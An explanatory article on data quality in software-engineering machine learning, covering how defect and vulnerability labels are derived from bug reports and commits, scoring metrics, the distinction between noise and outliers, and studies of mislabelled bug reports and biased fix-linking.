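# Data Quality and Reliable Machine Learning: How Software Engineering Studies Noise and Confounding in Training Data

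## What is training data, and how is it collected from software projects?

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns its behaviour. Programmers run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match those in the examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. If some of the answers in the examples are wrong, the model can learn the errors too. Research on data quality examines how often this happens, why, and how to address it. Software-engineering researchers took up the problem about twenty years ago because they train models on records from software projects, such as bug reports, code changes, and databases of known security flaws.

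Most of this work uses supervised learning, in which each example has features and a label. The features are measured properties that the model uses as input, such as the number of lines in a file. The label is the answer attached to the example, such as "defective" or "clean". The algorithm searches for a rule that predicts labels from features. To check whether the rule holds for new cases, researchers fit the model on one part of the examples, the training set, and compare its predictions with the labels in the rest, the test set. Those labels usually come from the same source as the training labels, so a good score shows that the model's predictions match the records, which may be wrong.

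Defect prediction uses past records to predict which files or changes in a software project contain bugs, so that a team knows where to focus its testing and review. Meta uses it daily. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rates every code change by its likelihood of causing trouble, chiefly an incident in a live product. At one setting, it flags 10% of changes, which include 60% of all the changes that cause incidents. About twenty of the company's tools use the score, and some machine-written changes with low scores enter the codebase without human review if they pass the other safety checks.

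Vulnerability detection here means using a trained model to decide whether a piece of code, usually a single function, contains a security flaw. A function is a named block of code that does one job.

### From bug report to training example

*When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) gives an example from Eclipse, a programming environment, that helps show how raw records become training examples. Someone reports that Eclipse generates faulty test code. The project's bug database stores the report under the number 42233, with a short description and a status. A developer takes on the bug, changes the code and submits the change to the project's version archive with the message "Fixed Bug 42233". A recorded change like this is called a commit, and a commit that repairs a defect is a bug-fixing commit.

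The archive holds the author, the date and the altered lines, but it has no field for the purpose of a change. A script has to infer that from the message. The script that Śliwerski and colleagues wrote treats every number in a message as a possible reference to a bug report, and scores each possible link twice:

- **Wording, 0 to 2 points.** The link earns a point if the number stands in a pattern such as "bug 42233", and another if the message contains a word like "fixed" or consists only of numbers.
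- **Agreement with the report, 0 to 4 points.** The link earns a point for each of these: the report has at some time had the status "fixed"; its short description appears in the message; the author of the commit was the developer responsible for the bug; an affected file is among the report's attachments.

The script keeps a link if it scores at least two points for agreement, or one for agreement and at least one for wording. For example, "Updated copyrights to 2004" produces a possible link to bug report number 2004, which the script drops because it scores zero on both.

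GitHub, which hosts the code of many projects, now automates part of this work. According to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*, when a developer writes "fixes" or "closes" and a report's number in a proposed change, GitHub links the two and closes the report once the project accepts the change. GitHub ignores the keyword if the change targets any branch other than the default one, so fixes on other branches are not linked this way.

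Once the links are in place, researchers can label files. In *Predicting Defects for Eclipse*, Zimmermann, Premraj and Zeller counted the fixes that touched each file. They assigned each defect to a release using the first value entered in the bug report's version field, because people change the field when a bug carries over into the next release. They counted defects separately for the six months before and the six months after a release. In their classification experiments, they labeled a file defective if it had at least one defect in the later period, and clean otherwise. By this rule, 14.8% of the 10,593 files in release 3.0 are defective.

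The features come from the source code and its history. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a parser over the archived code and recorded each file's total number of lines, the number of calls to other pieces of code, how deeply the code nests, and how many paths run through it, among other measures. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *Dealing with Noise in Defect Prediction*, used individual changes as examples. Their features also drew on history, including how many authors a file has had, how often it has changed before, and how many files changed in the same commit. They also turned every term in the code and commit messages into a feature, which produced 17,411 features for 1,800 changes in one project, Columba. To label changes, a researcher must also know which earlier commit introduced each bug. The usual tool for that is SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller that works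 backwards from the fix.

A row in a file-level table might describe a file with 640 lines, 3 authors, 12 earlier changes and 2 defects before release, and label it "defective". That label is all the row contains of the bug report, the discussion and the repair.

Few research groups build such tables by hand. Zhu, Furth and colleagues (2025), in *From Bugs to Benchmarks*, surveyed 151 defect data sets and found that 66 draw on bug and issue reports and 50 on version archives. Keyword searches helped to build 64 of the data sets, and 42 rely on matching records across sources. Only 16 involved collection by hand, and these have a median of 298 entries, compared with 1,158 for the automatically collected ones. Keyword searches take less work, but König, Goldenits and colleagues (2026), in *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models*, found that a keyword search recovers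 fewer than half of the fixes that people had validated by hand. They think the labels, not the models, limit what defect prediction can achieve.

### What a "clean" label means

Users report bugs to get them fixed, and developers write commit messages for colleagues, if for any reader. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) traces much of the noise in software-engineering data to researchers' use of records made earlier for other purposes.

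The "clean" label is the least reliable, because no one can certify that a file is free of bugs. A file counts as clean if no fix has been traced to it yet, so a file with an unnoticed bug gets the same label. Croft and colleagues describe the same problem in security, where no method can reliably prove that code has no vulnerabilities, so data sets generally count a function as safe if it has no "vulnerable" label.

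The "vulnerable" label is also indirect. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example. A function reads a length from data that an attacker controls, then copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer, so a length above 64 overwrites neighbouring memory. The repair rejects any length greater than the buffer's size. A data set built from such repairs labels the old version "vulnerable" because the repair changed it. That label establishes only that someone asserted a flaw. The repair is better evidence, since a developer with permission to change the code did so to remove the flaw, though some of the changed lines may be unrelated to security. An input that triggers the flaw, here one with a stated length of 65,535, demonstrates that the flaw exists.

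Croft and colleagues divide the sources of vulnerability labels into four kinds: databases kept by security vendors, the projects' own developers, automatic analysis tools, and artificial examples written to contain a known flaw. The artificial examples have correct labels by construction but lack much of the variety of real code. Big-Vul, a widely used set of 188,636 functions from real projects, relies on vendor databases. It labels every function changed by a security repair as vulnerable and the other functions in the same files as non-vulnerable. But a repair may change the faulty function, the functions that call it, the tests and some unrelated code. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes the resulting mislabelling as confusing participation in a repair with responsibility for the flaw.

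Zhang and Chen checked 35,849 "vulnerable" labels by having AI agents rebuild the old code and attack it. When the attacks were inconclusive, as they were for 7,981 labels, the researchers left the label undecided instead of changing it to "clean", because an attack on vulnerable code can fail if the agent tries the wrong inputs.

### How to score a model

Suppose a project has 1,000 files, of which 100 are defective. A model flags 80 files, and 60 of the flags are correct.

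| | Defective | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged files that are truly defective, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of truly defective files that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. When a team acts on the flags, low precision leads to wasted effort and low recall means that bugs reach users.

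Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94% here, but it is a poor guide when defects are rare. A model that flagged nothing would score 90% on the same files. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted a model on Eclipse 2.0 and tested it on Eclipse 3.0, where it had 86.1% accuracy and 17.1% recall. Since 14.8% of the files were defective, a model that flagged nothing would have had 85.2% accuracy.

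F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it is 0.67. It takes no account of the 880 clean files that the model rightly left alone, and it has no fixed value for guesswork. Kim and colleagues calculate that a coin toss earns an F1 of 0.375 in a project where 30% of the changes are buggy. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms, FN for missed defects and TN for clean files left alone, the formula is:

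MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing at random gives about 0. In the example it is 52,000 / 81,388, or 0.64.

All these scores depend on the test set, and an unbalanced one can make them worthless. König and colleagues tested their models on four collections of commits, three of which contain only confirmed bug fixes. On those three, a small language model called codegemma reached an F1 above 0.99 by calling nearly every commit a fix. On the fourth, which also contains other commits, its F1 was 0.40.

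### Noise, artefacts and confounders

Training data can mislead a model in several ways, and the remedies differ.

*Noise* is a recorded value that differs from the true one. Label noise is a wrong label, and attribute noise is a wrong feature value. For example, a file that had a bug may be labeled clean because the developer forgot to mention the bug report. An outlier, a value far from most others, is not necessarily noise. In Eclipse 3.0, most packages (groups of files) have no recorded defects and some have up to 65, but those high counts may be correct.

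A *measurement artefact* is a pattern that comes from how someone collected or measured the data. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, calculated that counting moved and rewritten lines of code as deleted would cut the measured median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3.

A *confounder* is a third factor that influences both a feature and the outcome, making the two appear linked when neither causes the other. In Gurov's first analysis, lines with more varied characters seemed to last longer, but the effect was due to length, because longer lines have more varied characters.

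### Why software projects are a good place to study bad data

Version archives keep old states of the code, with dates and authors, and bug databases keep old reports with their discussions. A researcher who doubts a label can therefore check these records years later to see what happened. A labelled photograph usually comes with no record of why someone chose the label.

Śliwerski and colleagues found an Eclipse commit with the message "Fixed bug 53784: .class file missing from jar file export". Report 53784 is about different results when running under the debugger, and the developer who made the commit was not responsible for it. The developer had mistyped the number of report 53284, which has exactly the description in the message. Under the scoring rule the link fails, so the file changed in the commit would enter the data as clean unless another fix touched it.

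Gurov used the same method to check the program that tracks lines of code through a project's history, comparing 200 of its results with the projects themselves. All 100 lines that the program had marked as deleted were gone, but 18 of the 100 it had marked as still present had also been deleted. All the errors were therefore missed deletions, which people using the data can allow for.

Software project records are incomplete, and a bug that nobody reported leaves no data to collect. Many commit messages do not mention a bug, and Nong and colleagues report that 78.9% of publicly listed vulnerabilities have no public example of an input that triggers the flaw.

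## Why is an outlier not the same as an error?

Nobody can check every row of a large data set against its source records, so people who clean data often look for values that stand out. This method finds some errors, but it also flags correct values that happen to be unusual and misses errors that look ordinary. Software-engineering researchers who study data quality therefore distinguish noise (wrong values) from outliers (extreme values).

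In a review of the field, *Data Sets and Data Quality in Software Engineering*, Liebchen and Shepperd (2008) distinguished outliers from noise, which they defined as incorrect data resulting from accidental or deliberate errors in capture, transfer or editing. They were much less concerned about outliers, because an extreme value may be correct, some statistical methods handle extremes well, and an unusual case is often worth studying to learn why it differs from the rest. In a follow-up under the same title, Liebchen and Shepperd (2016) added that outliers may help in detecting errors. An extreme value is therefore a reason to check the record, but it does not show that the record is wrong.

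### A worked example

Suppose a project has 1,000 files, with a mean length of 300 lines and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean) of 400. A simple outlier test computes a z-score for each file:

z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

A common rule flags every file with a z-score above 3 or below −3.

One file has 12,000 lines because it holds a long table of constants. Its z-score is (12,000 − 300) / 400, or about 29, so the test flags it even though the line count is correct. Another file has 250 lines and had a bug, but the developer who fixed it forgot to mention the bug report, so the file is wrongly labeled "clean". Its z-score is about −0.1, so the test misses the error. Testing the other features would not help, because the error is in the label, and "clean" is the most common label in the dataset.

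The test can miss wrong feature values in the same way. If a script drops a digit and records a 2,500-line file as having 250 lines, the wrong value has a z-score of −0.1, so the test misses it, though it would have flagged the correct value, which has a z-score of 5.5. If the script fails altogether and records a length of 0, the z-score is −0.75. The test can never flag a file in this project for being too short, because that would take a length below −900 lines.

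Whether the test flags a file also depends on the other files. Removing the 12,000-line file alone lowers the standard deviation from 400 to about 150 and the test's threshold from 1,500 lines to about 740. The test would then flag a correct 1,000-line file that it had passed before, even though that file's record had not changed.

Software data often have this lopsided shape, with many small values and a few very large ones. Bosu and MacDonell (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Data Quality Challenges in Empirical Software Engineering*, give this as a reason outliers are so common in the field. They cite a study by Lavazza and Morasca in which up to 57% of the points in one data set counted as outliers by the standards of ordinary regression. They also cite Hindle, German and Holt, who found that many very large commits, which researchers often treat as outliers, were fundamental to the architecture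 of the software. Deleting those commits as probable errors would have removed some of the most important events in the projects' histories.

According to Bosu and MacDonell, researchers nevertheless usually delete outliers. Some leave them in without comment, and others use robust methods, such as a regression that minimises the median squared error, so that a few distant points cannot pull the line towards them. Researchers can also split the data and model the unusual cases separately. Bosu and MacDonell advise finding out why each outlier exists before choosing a method, and they call "blanket discarding of unusual data points" ill-advised.

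### The case for treating them alike

Some machine-learning researchers count outliers as noise. In *Experiments with noise filtering in a medical domain*, Gamberger, Lavrač and Grošelj (1999) used "noise" for every example that does not follow the same model as the rest, whether it is an error or a rare but correct case. They acknowledged that this departs from standard terminology, but reasoned that a learning algorithm looking for a simple rule has to complicate the rule to fit either a mislabeled example or a correct exception. They therefore wanted to remove both before training, and expected the resulting rule to be simpler and more accurate on new cases.

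One study tested noise filters on the records of 327 patients, 229 of whom had coronary artery disease according to an X-ray examination of the arteries. A medical evaluation found that the examples the filters picked out were either noisy or not typical of their class. So some of the records flagged as noise belonged to patients with a correct diagnosis.

The argument holds for training but is weaker once the model is in use. A typing error in an old record carries no information about the next patient, but atypical patients will keep arriving, and a model trained without any has little basis for predictions about them. Very long source files will also keep appearing in a project, and if they are unusually prone to defects, a team that removes them from the training data loses examples of the cases it most wants to predict.

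A year later, Gamberger and colleagues (2000) described a procedure that partly answers this objection. The algorithm sets suspicious examples aside and shows them to an expert, who separates errors from outliers. The general rule is then learned from error-free data, and the outliers can be added back as exceptions to it. Both are still called "noise" at the start, but the procedure depends on the distinction that Liebchen and Shepperd make, and on the expert knowing something that is not in the data.

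Survey statisticians also have to separate extreme errors from true outliers, because a few firms in a business survey really are enormous. Chambers and colleagues (2004) tested two automatic methods on a survey that contained both. One method searches for an error-free subset of the data, fits a regression to it, and uses the regression to identify errors in the rest. This approach checks whether a value fits what else is known about the firm. A huge turnover is plausible for a firm with a huge workforce and suspicious for one with three employees. The same check would help with the 12,000-line file, which should also be large in bytes.

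### What to ask about a record

Extremeness alone cannot show whether a value is wrong, so a researcher has to look at how the record came about. Bosu and MacDonell (2019), in *Experience*, examined 13 data sets that researchers use to predict how much work a software project will take. One of them, the Desharnais data, describes 81 projects from ten Canadian organisations. It gives each project's size in function points, a measure of how much a program does for its users, in both raw and adjusted form. In some versions of the file, the names of these two columns are swapped, so anyone who uses the raw sizes is really using the adjusted ones. No outlier test can detect this, because swapping the names leaves every number unchanged. A simple calculation can detect it, yet researchers went on using the faulty version.

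Recalculation can also expose many of the errors that Johnson and Disney reported in a 1999 study, which Liebchen and Shepperd discuss. Ten people recorded data by hand on 89 of their own small projects, and the researchers counted 1,539 errors in the records. Almost half were calculation mistakes. A miscalculated value need not be an outlier, but someone who knows the formula can find it by redoing the calculation.

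Interpreting a value also requires knowing who entered it and what they meant. Among the 13 data sets, Bosu and MacDonell found missing values written as a question mark, a blank, 0 and −1. A data set of IBM projects from the 1970s uses zeros for missing values, and just over 20% of the entries in one column are missing. A reader who does not know this will take the zeros for measurements. The China data set, with 499 projects, has many zeros and no documentation. The professor who oversees the public repository where it appears told Bosu and MacDonell that he had received it without background information, so there may be no way to find out what its zeros mean.

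Finally, the same error can be harmless for one use of the data and serious for another. One paper that Liebchen and Shepperd reviewed suggested that researchers could ignore random errors because they would cancel out in the long run. Liebchen and Shepperd replied that an average may still be accurate, but that random errors increase the spread of the data, which makes it harder to fit a prediction model or to tell a better model from a worse one. Whether an outlier causes problems also depends on the use. The 12,000-line file belongs in any estimate of how much code a team has to maintain, but it distorts the mean as a measure of a typical file's length.

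### Four definitions of data quality

Liebchen and Shepperd noted in 2008 that the most widely accepted definition of good data is data that are fit for their purpose. They agreed that nobody can judge quality without some purpose in mind, but limited their own review to accuracy. They explained in 2016 that they did this because fitness for purpose would be very hard to measure across a whole field, since the uses of a data set change and nobody can know them in advance.

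Liebchen and Shepperd's narrower definition leaves out several things that most people would call faults. It excludes missing values because a gap is easy to see and so less likely to mislead anyone. It also excludes duplicates and contradictions, as long as they reflect the true data. If a project contains two identical files, for example, two identical rows are an accurate record of it, and Liebchen and Shepperd think the prediction system should handle them.

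The argument about missing values depends on people marking them clearly, but the zeros in the IBM data show that people do not always do this. A zero that stands for "unknown" differs from the true value, so it is noise even under the narrow definition. Duplicates are a harder case because two identical rows can both be correct and still spoil an experiment if one is in the training set and the other in the test set.

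The opposite mistake is to treat complete data as accurate. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group collects project records from companies and grades each one from A to D, and researchers often keep only the As and Bs. Liebchen and Shepperd point out that the grade mainly reflects how many fields the company filled in, and that a complete record may contain many wrong values.

The taxonomy that Bosu and MacDonell drew up is much broader. They collected 74 mentions of data problems from 57 papers and sorted them into three classes:

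- **Accuracy:** noise, outliers, incompleteness, inconsistency and redundancy.
- **Relevance:** whether the data come from a mixture of sources, whether there are enough of them, and whether they are out of date.
- **Provenance:** whether commercial secrecy limits what the owner will release, whether other researchers can get the data, and whether they can trust them.

About 65% of the mentions concerned accuracy and only 12% concerned provenance, although researchers need provenance to tell an error from a correct extreme value. In their taxonomy, Bosu and MacDonell define accuracy as correctness or the absence of noise and list outliers under it, but they warn that outliers may well be valid. Their list makes most sense as a set of things to check, since some items may turn out not to be faults.

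Companies can also use ISO/IEC 25012, an international standard for structured data in computer systems, which ISO (2008) published and confirmed as current in 2025. It has fifteen characteristics, whose wording Cooper gives in *Mind the Gap*. Five are inherent in the data: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness (whether the data are of the right age). Availability, portability and recoverability depend on the computer system, and the other seven, which include precision and traceability, involve both. Accuracy here means that the data correctly represent the true value, so a value's distance from other values is irrelevant, as it is for Liebchen and Shepperd. But *ISO 25012*, a guide to the standard, describes quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of the organisation that owns them, so quality also depends on what the data are for.

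The standard has no separate characteristic for duplicates. Cooper notes that they come up only under efficiency, as a waste of resources. When Croft and colleagues applied the standard to vulnerability data, they had to add a uniqueness attribute. They dropped credibility because it is hard to quantify, and relied instead on their data sets having come from peer-reviewed research or respected government bodies.

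| Definition | Missing values | Duplicates | Correct but extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (Liebchen and Shepperd) | Not a quality problem | Not a quality problem if they reflect the true data | Not a quality problem |
| Fitness for purpose | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
| Taxonomy (Bosu and MacDonell) | Under accuracy | Under accuracy, as redundancy | Under accuracy, though they may be valid |
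| ISO/IEC 25012 | Under completeness | Only under efficiency | Not mentioned |

The choice of definition affects what a researcher reports. A table of 1,000 rows with 300 exact copies and no wrong values has no faults under the narrow definition but a serious one under the taxonomy. A reader told that a data set is "clean" needs to know which definition the writer used.

### How well researchers keep to the distinction

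Few papers in empirical software engineering have discussed data quality. In 2008, Liebchen and Shepperd searched three databases, went through one journal and several conference series by hand, and found only 23 papers that dealt with it explicitly. Of these, 17 called noise a significant problem and 2 said it was not. By 2016 they counted 283 papers, roughly 1% of the about 28,900 search results for the field as a whole, though they call this a very crude measure.

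Some of the increase comes from better searching. The 2008 search used only the phrase "data quality", and later reviewers who also tried terms such as "noise" and "erroneous data" found another 76 papers from the same period. The later reviews also differed in which papers they found. Three of them covered all of 2008 and 2009, but for those years one pair had only 9 papers in common out of 69. The exact counts are therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that most studies ignore the subject does not depend on them.

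In this small literature, the distinction between outliers and errors often gets lost when researchers automate the search for errors. Liebchen and Shepperd found 30 papers that used some automated process. They concede that the algorithms rely largely on outlier detection, and they warn against automatically treating outliers as noise. The distinction is hard to automate because software can measure how far a value lies from the others but usually has no access to the true value.

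The tools available may also influence which problems researchers notice. *Data Quality in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bosu and MacDonell, 2013), a separate review of 221 studies from 2007 to 2012, found that 57% did not report on the quality of their data. Of the problems the other studies raised, 42% were missing values, 33% were outliers and 13% were noise. Bosu and MacDonell suggest that missing values and outliers may lead the list because they are easy to detect, though they may also just be more common. In addition, 57% of the studies did not describe how the data were collected, and without that information a reader cannot tell whether an odd value is an error.

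Bosu and MacDonell ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure noise in the 13 data sets on project effort. They first checked the formulas behind the calculated columns and found no mistakes. Then they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict which of four effort levels each project fell into, and counted every wrong prediction as noise. By this measure, they found noise levels between 2% and 50%.

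The 50% came from a Finnish data set with 38 projects. It seems unlikely that half of those records are wrong, and Bosu and MacDonell say that their figures are only a guide. A project can be hard to predict because it was unusual, or because 38 examples are too few to learn from. Smaller data sets generally had higher "noise" levels, as one would expect if the measure partly reflects a shortage of examples.

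The 13 data sets ranked differently by outliers than by "noise". Each had some outliers among its effort values, from 3% in the Finnish data to 17% in a Turkish set of 12 projects. The Finnish data had the highest share of "noise" and the lowest share of outliers. In data from a Japanese user group, 2% of the projects counted as noise and 13% as outliers. If both measures tracked errors, their results should not differ so widely.

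### What 374 defect data sets show

The largest relevant study, *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (Dapaah and Grabowski, 2025), scored 374 defect-prediction data sets from three public collections on five data quality problems. It then examined how the scores related to the performance of models trained on the data.

They used five kinds of model with the default settings of a standard library: decision trees; random forests, which combine many trees; naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent evidence; support vector machines, which draw a boundary using the cases nearest to it; and a small neural network. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean files that the model does not flag. The decision trees did best, with a mean of 0.67, and the support vector machines scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

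Dapaah and Grabowski fitted another model to separate the effects of the five problems. It predicts balanced accuracy from the five scores by adding up one curve for each problem, so they could see where each curve turns downward and how much each problem contributes.

| Problem | What the score measures | Where performance starts to fall | Share of influence, by type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
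| Class overlap | How often neighbouring examples have different labels | 0.18–0.20 | 15–34% |
| Class imbalance | How unequal the numbers of defective and clean files are | 0.65–0.70 | 15–34% |
| Irrelevant features | How little information the features share with the label | About 0.94 | 11–27% |
| Attribute noise | How much of the variation in the features has nothing to do with the label | Varies by model | 7–46% |
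| Outliers | The share of feature values far outside the middle half of the data | Varies by model | 6–12% |

By Dapaah and Grabowski's formula, an imbalance threshold of 0.65 to 0.70 means that about 13% to 15% of the files are defective. Eclipse 3.0, with 14.8%, falls in that range. They sometimes describe the irrelevance threshold of 0.94 as a proportion of the features, but their formula is one minus the information that a feature shares with the label, so the figure does not mean that 94% of the features are useless.

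The average data set in the collection is at or past all three limits, with scores of 0.21 for overlap, about 0.67 for imbalance and 0.96 for irrelevance. The problems also nearly always occur together. Even attribute noise, the least common, appears alongside each of the others in more than 93% of the data sets. This is partly because the study's outlier rule will flag something in almost any real data set. The least affected of the 374 still had 2% of its values flagged.

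Outliers mattered least for most of the models, and were sometimes associated with better results. Decision trees, random forests and neural networks performed slightly better, by 0.01 to 0.02 in balanced accuracy, once more than about 7% or 8% of the values were outliers. The tree-based models gained only when there were relatively few irrelevant features. Dapaah and Grabowski think that extreme values may help such models place their boundaries. Support vector machines gained mainly when the classes overlapped a lot. Naive Bayes also seemed to gain, but Dapaah and Grabowski attribute this to extreme values distorting the bell curves that the model fits to the data. They conclude that people should not remove outliers automatically.

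These effects are small, and the design cannot show that outliers caused them. Dapaah and Grabowski trained each model once on a single split of each data set, and they warn that their curves describe associations. Many of the data sets are also successive versions of the same project, including 23 from Elasticsearch, a search program, so the 374 data sets are not independent tests.

Neither the outlier score nor the noise score measures errors. To find outliers, the researchers used the quartiles of each feature, the values that mark off its lowest and highest quarters. They flagged any value that was below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than one and a half times the distance between the two. A mistyped length and a correct length of 12,000 lines would count equally. Outliers sometimes go with better performance, which fits the view that many of them are correct and informative,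 but nobody checked whether they were.

Their "attribute noise" is further from the usual meaning. The score compares how much of the variation in the features is unrelated to the label with how much is related. A column giving the day of the month each file was created could be correct in every row and would still raise the score, because the day has nothing to do with defects. If a faulty script had multiplied every file length by ten, every entry would be wrong and the score would stay the same. Under Liebchen and Shepperd's definition, the score measures unhelpful features rather than noise.

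The study doesn't measure label errors, but they may affect its score for class overlap. If a file has a bug that nobody reported, it will be labelled "clean" even when its neighbours are labelled "defective", which adds to the overlap. Some of the damage that Dapaah and Grabowski attribute to overlap could therefore come from label noise, though the amount can't be determined from their data.

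## Where do wrong labels and faulty measurements come from?

To find label errors, someone has to judge the original records again. Research teams have done this for most of the steps that turn a developer's notes into a data set. The errors start with what people type, and each later step can add more.

### Records that people type in

In the Personal Software Process, programmers log their working time, the size of their programs and their defects, then use the figures to plan the next project. *A Critical Analysis of PSP Data Quality* (Johnson and Disney, 1999) found 1,539 errors in such logs. Better tools could prevent the calculation mistakes, but about 830 errors would remain, or nine per project. According to Liebchen and Shepperd, missing entries were another large problem. Johnson and Disney advised against collecting such data by hand and recommended external measures, which Liebchen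 and Shepperd take to mean checks against a second source. Only ten people took part, so the error rate may be different elsewhere.

Scripts now collect most defect data, but they still rely on what people typed, including the type of each bug report, the versions the bug affects and the commit messages.

### Bug reports that do not describe bugs

A bug tracker is a program that stores a project's reports, each with a type such as "bug", "improvement" or "feature request". A script that builds a defect data set usually keeps the reports of type "bug" without checking that the type is right.

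In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller checked 7,401 reports that five open-source Java projects had marked as fixed. Herzig read every report and its discussion, and looked at the code change if the problem was still unclear. Just then classified the 3,093 reports that Herzig thought had the wrong type, without seeing Herzig's answers. They disagreed on 340 and settled those together. The reading took 725 hours.

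A report counted as a bug only if resolving it meant correcting what the code does. By that rule, 33.8% of the reports labelled as bugs were something else: 9.0% were improvements, 5.1% concerned documentation, 3.9% asked for new features, 2.8% led developers to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, and 13.0% were other tasks, such as work on tests. For example, one user reported that the Tomcat web server ignored a certain setting, and the developers resolved the report by correcting the setting's spelling in the manual. Under 3% of the reports labelled as feature requests or improvements were really bugs.

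These figures are probably too low under the rules the researchers used, because Just did not recheck the reports that Herzig had accepted, and both kept the original type when in doubt.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports get the wrong type because the person who files the report chooses it. That person is often a user who cannot see the code and regards any unexpected behaviour as a bug. Many trackers also select "bug" by default. The developer who resolves the problem knows what it was, but gains little by going back to change the type. The errors also depend on which types the tracker offers. In the three projects that used Jira, a tracker with several report types, at most 9% of the feature requests had the wrong type. In the two projects that used Bugzilla, which had fewer types by default, the shares were 57% and 60%, because people who wanted to file anything other than a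 bug had to call it a feature request.

Wrong report types lead to wrong file labels. Java developers write much of their documentation as comments in the source files, so when a file changes in response to a "bug" report, a script will count even a corrected comment as a repaired defect. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug, with projects ranging from 21% in Tomcat to 70% in HTTPClient. The researchers also ranked files by their number of bugs, and between 16% and 40% of the top tenth no longer belonged there once the report types were corrected. They named the Eclipse data that Zeller had helped to publish among the affected data sets.

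Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019) confirmed the result in a larger check, *Issues with SZZ*. They had two people independently classify 11,295 reports labeled as bugs, from 38 projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source programs. In the median project, 42.3% of these reports were not bugs, and even in the best project about a fifth were not. They also sampled 1,833 reports of other types and found that 1.3% were bugs.

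How many of these types are errors depends on what counts as a bug. Jackrabbit, one of the five projects in the 2013 study, had a report that large queries to an Oracle database used too much memory. Herzig and colleagues classed it as an improvement, because the program did what its authors intended and the developers replaced the algorithm with a more efficient one. A user whose server ran out of memory might call it a bug. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that different rules would give different figures, and Herbold and colleagues add that the developers may not be wrong, since a tracker is a list of things to deal with. The labels become wrong when a researcher treats those things as defects.

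### Fixes that nobody linked to a report

Even a report of a real bug is usually missing from the data if the developer left its number out of the commit message. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, measured how often developers include the number. They searched the messages for possible report numbers and kept those that matched a report in the bug database marked as fixed within seven days of the commit. To test the search, they read 1,500 messages in which it had found no link and discovered six that it had missed, so nearly all the missing links were ones that developers never wrote.

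| Project | Fixed bugs | Linked to a commit | Share linked | Median experience of fixers, all fixed bugs | Median experience of fixers, linked bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 34,914 | 31% | 188 | 457 |
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 686 | 50% | 26 | 31 |
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 37,498 | 55% | 227 | 277 |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 2,754 | 8% | 149 | 219 |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 45,527 | 39% | 179 | 218 |
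| AspectJ | 1,121 | 343 | 31% | 114 | 89 |

Experience here means the number of bugs the person had already marked as fixed. In the four largest projects, the people who fixed linked bugs had more experience, and the differences were statistically significant. The differences were not significant in the Apache web server and AspectJ.

Developers also linked serious bugs less often than minor ones. Bird and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought developers would take more care over serious bugs. In the Apache web server, developers linked 63% of the minor bugs they fixed but only 15% of the "blockers", the bugs that stop people using a function altogether. The trend was similar in Gnome and Eclipse. Bird and colleagues found no evidence that developers link less as a release approaches, so release pressure does not seem to explain the difference.

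The data therefore over-represent small bugs and the work of long-standing developers. A researcher who did not account for this bias could conclude that experienced developers make more mistakes, and a model trained on the data could give too little weight to the code where the worst bugs occur.

A year later, Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, looked for the same patterns in IBM Jazz, a commercial project whose tools require developers to name the report that each change addresses. There, 85% of the fixed defects had a link. The difference in severity disappeared, but the developers who fixed linked bugs were still more experienced. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such biases probably come more from how people develop software than from the scripts that search for links. This evidence comes from one project with incomplete links, but it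 suggests that a tool that enforces links can remove one bias and leave another.

### Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it

SZZ first identifies bug-fixing commits using the scoring rules of Śliwerski and colleagues, then looks for the commit that introduced each bug.

Suppose a shop's program calculates postage, and line 2 of a file decides which parcels pay extra.

| Commit | Date | Parcels that pay extra under line 2 |
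|---|---|---|
| A | January | 20 kg or more |
| B | March | more than 20 kg |
| C | June | 20 kg or more |

In May, somebody reports that parcels of exactly 20 kg go at the low rate. Commit C has the message "Fixed bug 512", which is the number of that report. SZZ then proceeds as follows:

1. It matches the number in the message to the report and marks C as a bug-fixing commit.
2. It lists the existing lines that C changed or deleted, here only line 2.
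3. It looks up the last commit before C that touched each of those lines, using a command that version archives provide for this. For line 2, that is B.
4. It compares dates. B came before the report, so SZZ marks B as the commit that introduced the bug.

A commit made after a bug report cannot have caused the reported problem. SZZ keeps such a commit only if it was itself a bug fix, which may have been incomplete, or if it introduced another bug.

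SZZ gives the right answer here, but small changes to the example can make it wrong. Suppose the mistake was already in A, and B only changed the spacing of line 2. SZZ would still mark B, because B was the last commit to touch the line. B would then be wrongly labeled buggy, and A wrongly labeled clean.

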